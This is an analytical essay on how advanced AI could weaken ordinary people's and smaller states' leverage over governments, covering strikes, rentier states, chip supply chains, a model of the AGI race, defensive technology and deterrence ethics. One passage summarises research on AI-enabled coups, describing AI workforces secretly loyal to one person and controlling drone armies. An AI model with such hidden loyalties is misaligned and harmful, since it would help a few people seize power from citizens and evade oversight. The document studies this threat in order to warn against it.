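*Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* suggests that the period since industrialisation has been unusual in history. Factories brought workers together in cities, where they could organise, and states came to depend on the work, taxes and military service of ordinary people. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that AI could end this dependence. Governments and companies pay for schools, salaries and welfare partly because productive people make them richer, and they would lose that incentive if AI did the work. *The benevolence of the butcher*, another online essay, says strikes would be pointless in such a world because workers would be withholding labour that no one wants.

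That describes a fully automated economy. Before then, the power to strike would probably become very uneven. If AI could do office work but not repairs, a strike by accountants would do little damage, while a strike by the technicians who keep data centres running could do more than ever. But a government can afford to pay a few thousand technicians well, and they may not want to strike to protect other people's pensions. Fearon thinks large numbers of people are slow to reorganise their daily work, even when the ideas behind the change are good. If so, workers may keep some leverage for years after AI becomes able to replace them.

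Refusal by soldiers and officials can matter even more than strikes. In August 1991, a group of Soviet hardliners, including the defence minister, Yazov, tried to seize power and sent tanks into Moscow. The country had the largest nuclear arsenal in the world, but it was no use to the plotters when some units changed sides and special forces commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament. The coup collapsed within three days.

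In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could remove this obstacle. In Fearon's summary, a head of state, military official or leader of an AI project might create an AI workforce that is loyal, perhaps secretly, to one person and that may control armies of robots and drones.

*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* points out that such an army would still need people for supplies and maintenance. But it would need fewer of them, which would make a conspiracy easier to keep secret. If each participant independently has a 1% chance of exposing a plot, the plot has less than a 1% chance of staying secret with 500 participants and an 82% chance with 20.

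Designers could build military AI to refuse unlawful orders or to require approval from several officials. This might be more reliable than depending on soldiers, who often obey unlawful orders, but it would protect citizens only if someone independent of the government could check the software for hidden loyalties.

Governments also need people's money. Drago and Laine compare a future state that lives on income from AI to a "rentier state", which lives on income from a resource such as oil and so has less reason to care whether its people are productive. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison. It draws on the theory of "gradual disempowerment" by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in which governments stop responding to citizens as AI replaces people as the main source of growth, even if nobody seizes power.

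The paper recommends that governments pass the tax before they lose their incentive to help citizens. That timing makes sense, but a government that depended on an AI tax for its revenue would be the kind of rentier state the paper warns about. The tax would help citizens only if they kept control of the money.

Oil states are weaker evidence for this theory than they seem. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner (2021) report substantial evidence against a general political "resource curse" and attribute the apparent curse to particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that two of its examples, Norway and Congo, differ in too many other ways to prove much.

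Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a better-matched pair, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had slightly over $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had long been under a single autocrat. Deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats with oil money provide welfare when they need it to stay in power, as in Oman, where the ruler feared a revolt. The size of the oil income therefore mattered less than whether people could threaten their ruler. Drago and Laine doubt that a revolt would much threaten a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

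*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, argues that people would still own capital after they lost their wages, and could impose a tax of more than 50% on any income AI systems earned. It also estimates that, if AI does what its owners want, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than a few people gaining extreme power. This is a good objection to the idea that everyone would lose control, but it doesn't help people who own no capital.

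Another reply, in *How to Count AIs* (2026), is that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Hadshar is less confident. In Qureshi's summary, she thinks elections, laws and the threat of strikes could all formally remain but stop having much effect. A vote removes a government only if officials and soldiers carry out the result, so it depends partly on their power to refuse orders from a government that has lost, which AI could weaken.

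Norway is the most hopeful precedent. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. To copy Norway, a country would need to establish its citizens' claims on AI income while those citizens still had the power to insist on them.

A state without its own AI industry has a further problem, because much of the income from AI may go abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) treats the foreign-owned share of AI as an important variable for this reason. Suppose companies in Sund pay $50 billion for AI to do work that used to pay $100 billion in wages, and Sund taxes wages and profits at 30%. Sund used to collect $30 billion in tax on those wages. If its own companies supply the AI at negligible cost, it still collects $30 billion, because the whole $100 billion becomes profit at home. If Norland's companies supply the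 AI, $50 billion goes abroad and Sund collects only $15 billion.

### Scarce steps in making chips

Some non-nuclear states control things that AI developers need. Factories in Taiwan make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. If Sund were the only supplier of these machines, it could threaten to stop selling them to Norland, which could not easily buy them elsewhere.

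Miles Brundage proposes using access to chips to enforce safety standards. States that broke the rules could lose access to new chips, design tools or cloud computing, and suppliers might switch off hardware remotely. He has a coalition of states in mind, but a single supplier could make a similar threat to defend itself.

Unlike the threat from a submarine that nobody can find, this leverage works slowly, and Norland could find ways around it. Norland's existing chips would keep running, so an embargo would limit its future growth more than its present strength. Norland could also stockpile chips in advance or build its own factories, and an AI lead might help it do so sooner.

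Supply chains also create dependence in both directions. ASML relies on American technology, and after American pressure the Dutch government stopped it from sending its most advanced machines to China. A stronger partner can therefore use a supplier's leverage for its own ends.

Being indispensable can also be dangerous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that competition over AI would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Taiwan's chip factories might deter an invasion that would wreck them, but they also give both great powers a stronger reason to care who controls the island. A scarce product would probably help Sund most by giving other countries a reason to defend it.

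### Is there a second strike in an AI race?

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that in a race to AGI "there is no credible threat of a second strike". In Tan's model, two players race to deploy AGI, and the winner takes nearly everything if it is safe, but the disaster hits both players equally if it isn't.

Write *V* for the value of safe AGI, *I* for the cost of deploying it, *π* for the chance that it is safe and *D* for the damage a disaster does to each player. *S* is the share of the value that the loser gets. The player that deploys first can expect

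(1 − *S*) × *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I*

and the other can expect

*S* × *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D*

The disaster term is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*) × *π*), however large *D* is. But in a nuclear standoff, a state that waits stays safe as long as its rival waits too, so a state considering an attack has to count the whole of *D* as a possible loss. If *π* now means the chance that a first strike succeeds, attacking is better than waiting only when *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*.

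The table uses invented values, with *I* at 10, *π* at one half and *S* at zero.

| Damage from a disaster | Prize needed to start a nuclear war | Prize needed to deploy AGI first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 120 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1,020 | 20 |

If the damage is 100 and the prize is 50, the player that deploys first expects to lose 35. It deploys anyway, because it would expect to lose 50 if its rival deployed first.

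The result depends on two strong assumptions. One is that the rival will deploy no matter what happens. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model covers the choice before a race begins, while his covers a race already under way. The distinction is fair, but a government that can still persuade its rival to stop is in the situation Abraham and colleagues describe.

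The other assumption is that the loser gets almost nothing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar view the "dominance doctrine". It holds that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI could neutralise everyone else's defences using few resources. If the loser instead keeps 40% of the value, the prize needed to make deploying first worthwhile in the table's example rises from 20 to 100. If the loser keeps half, going first has no advantage. Tan therefore recommends agreements to share the prize.

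A state with nuclear weapons might secure a share without an agreement. Fearon argues that a state that can destroy some of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade, even if the attacker has swarms of AI-controlled drones. If he is right, a nuclear-armed loser keeps its independence and Tan's model overestimates what the winner gains. A loser without nuclear weapons has to rely on its allies, the winner's promises, or something the winner still needs.

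Even a nuclear state would struggle to deter a rival from *developing* superintelligent AI, because it might not notice in time. In 1949, British and American weather aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test. The Modern War Institute expects no comparable sign of the first superintelligent system.

### Technologies that protect

Weaker parties might do better by protecting themselves than by making threats. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed that developers favour technologies that protect people over ones that help to attack or control them. He called the approach "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for "defensive" or "decentralised". Examples of protective technologies include better vaccines, cleaner indoor air, encryption and more secure software.

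The Soviet reformers wanted armies that could protect their own country without making its neighbours less safe. Encryption meets this standard about as well as Jervis's hidden submarines do, because encrypting one person's messages doesn't make anyone else's easier to read.

The emphasis on decentralisation matters for populations because a government could also fight an engineered disease by tracking everyone's movements, which would protect its citizens from the disease but leave them more exposed to the government. Drago and Laine likewise want to harden the world against AI catastrophes, spread AI widely and strengthen democracy.

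But people probably can't keep defence apart from offence in AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can improve cybersecurity but is also a powerful tool for undermining it. A system that finds software flaws for an owner to repair can find the same flaws for an attacker. They also cite analysts who fear that AI will favour attackers, for example by helping them to invent biological weapons. Inspectors can't easily tell what an AI system is for, whereas NATO could count Soviet tanks.

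Defence is easier to separate from offence in finished products than in the AI that designs them. An air filter can't be used to attack anyone, even if the AI that improved it could also help design a pathogen. Governments could therefore subsidise filters, vaccines and secure software without first deciding whether AI as a whole favours defence. Whether these would be enough depends on how quickly attackers improve.

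This kind of protection also does little for people whose government has stopped needing them. A person with an encrypted phone and clean air may still have no income, and neither gives the government a reason to provide one.

### The morality of threats

A minimum nuclear deterrent works by threatening to kill huge numbers of people who had no part in the decision to attack. If killing them would be wrong, it seems wrong to intend to do it, and a sincere threat includes that intention. In 1978 the philosopher Gregory Kavka replied that it can be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out, if forming it is the best way to prevent an attack. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), accepted deterrence more reluctantly, as a response to a permanent emergency that states must try to escape.

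Kavka's reply is persuasive if deterrence works and the alternative is conquest or annihilation. It is less persuasive if weapons can go off by mistake, because people would then die without the threat having protected anyone. Suppose each nuclear state has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a nuclear disaster by accident. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 5% with one such state, 36% with nine, and 63% with 20. The true yearly risk per state is unknown, but it would have to fall as more states acquired weapons to keep the total risk from rising.

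Waltz thought the gradual spread of nuclear weapons might do more good than harm, because even reckless governments become cautious when a mistake could destroy them. This may be true of governments that want to survive. Fearon's main worry about AGI is that it would help individuals and small groups get biological, chemical and perhaps radiological weapons. Such groups may have no territory or population to lose, and a victim may not know whom to punish. If populations tried to protect themselves by acquiring such weapons, everyone's safety would depend on the most reckless group.

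Threats to strike, disobey orders or stop exporting chips are much easier to justify than nuclear threats. Carrying them out can also hurt innocent people, as when a strike closes hospitals, but the people responsible can usually stop before the damage becomes irreversible. As more people become able to make such threats, the danger doesn't grow in the same way.
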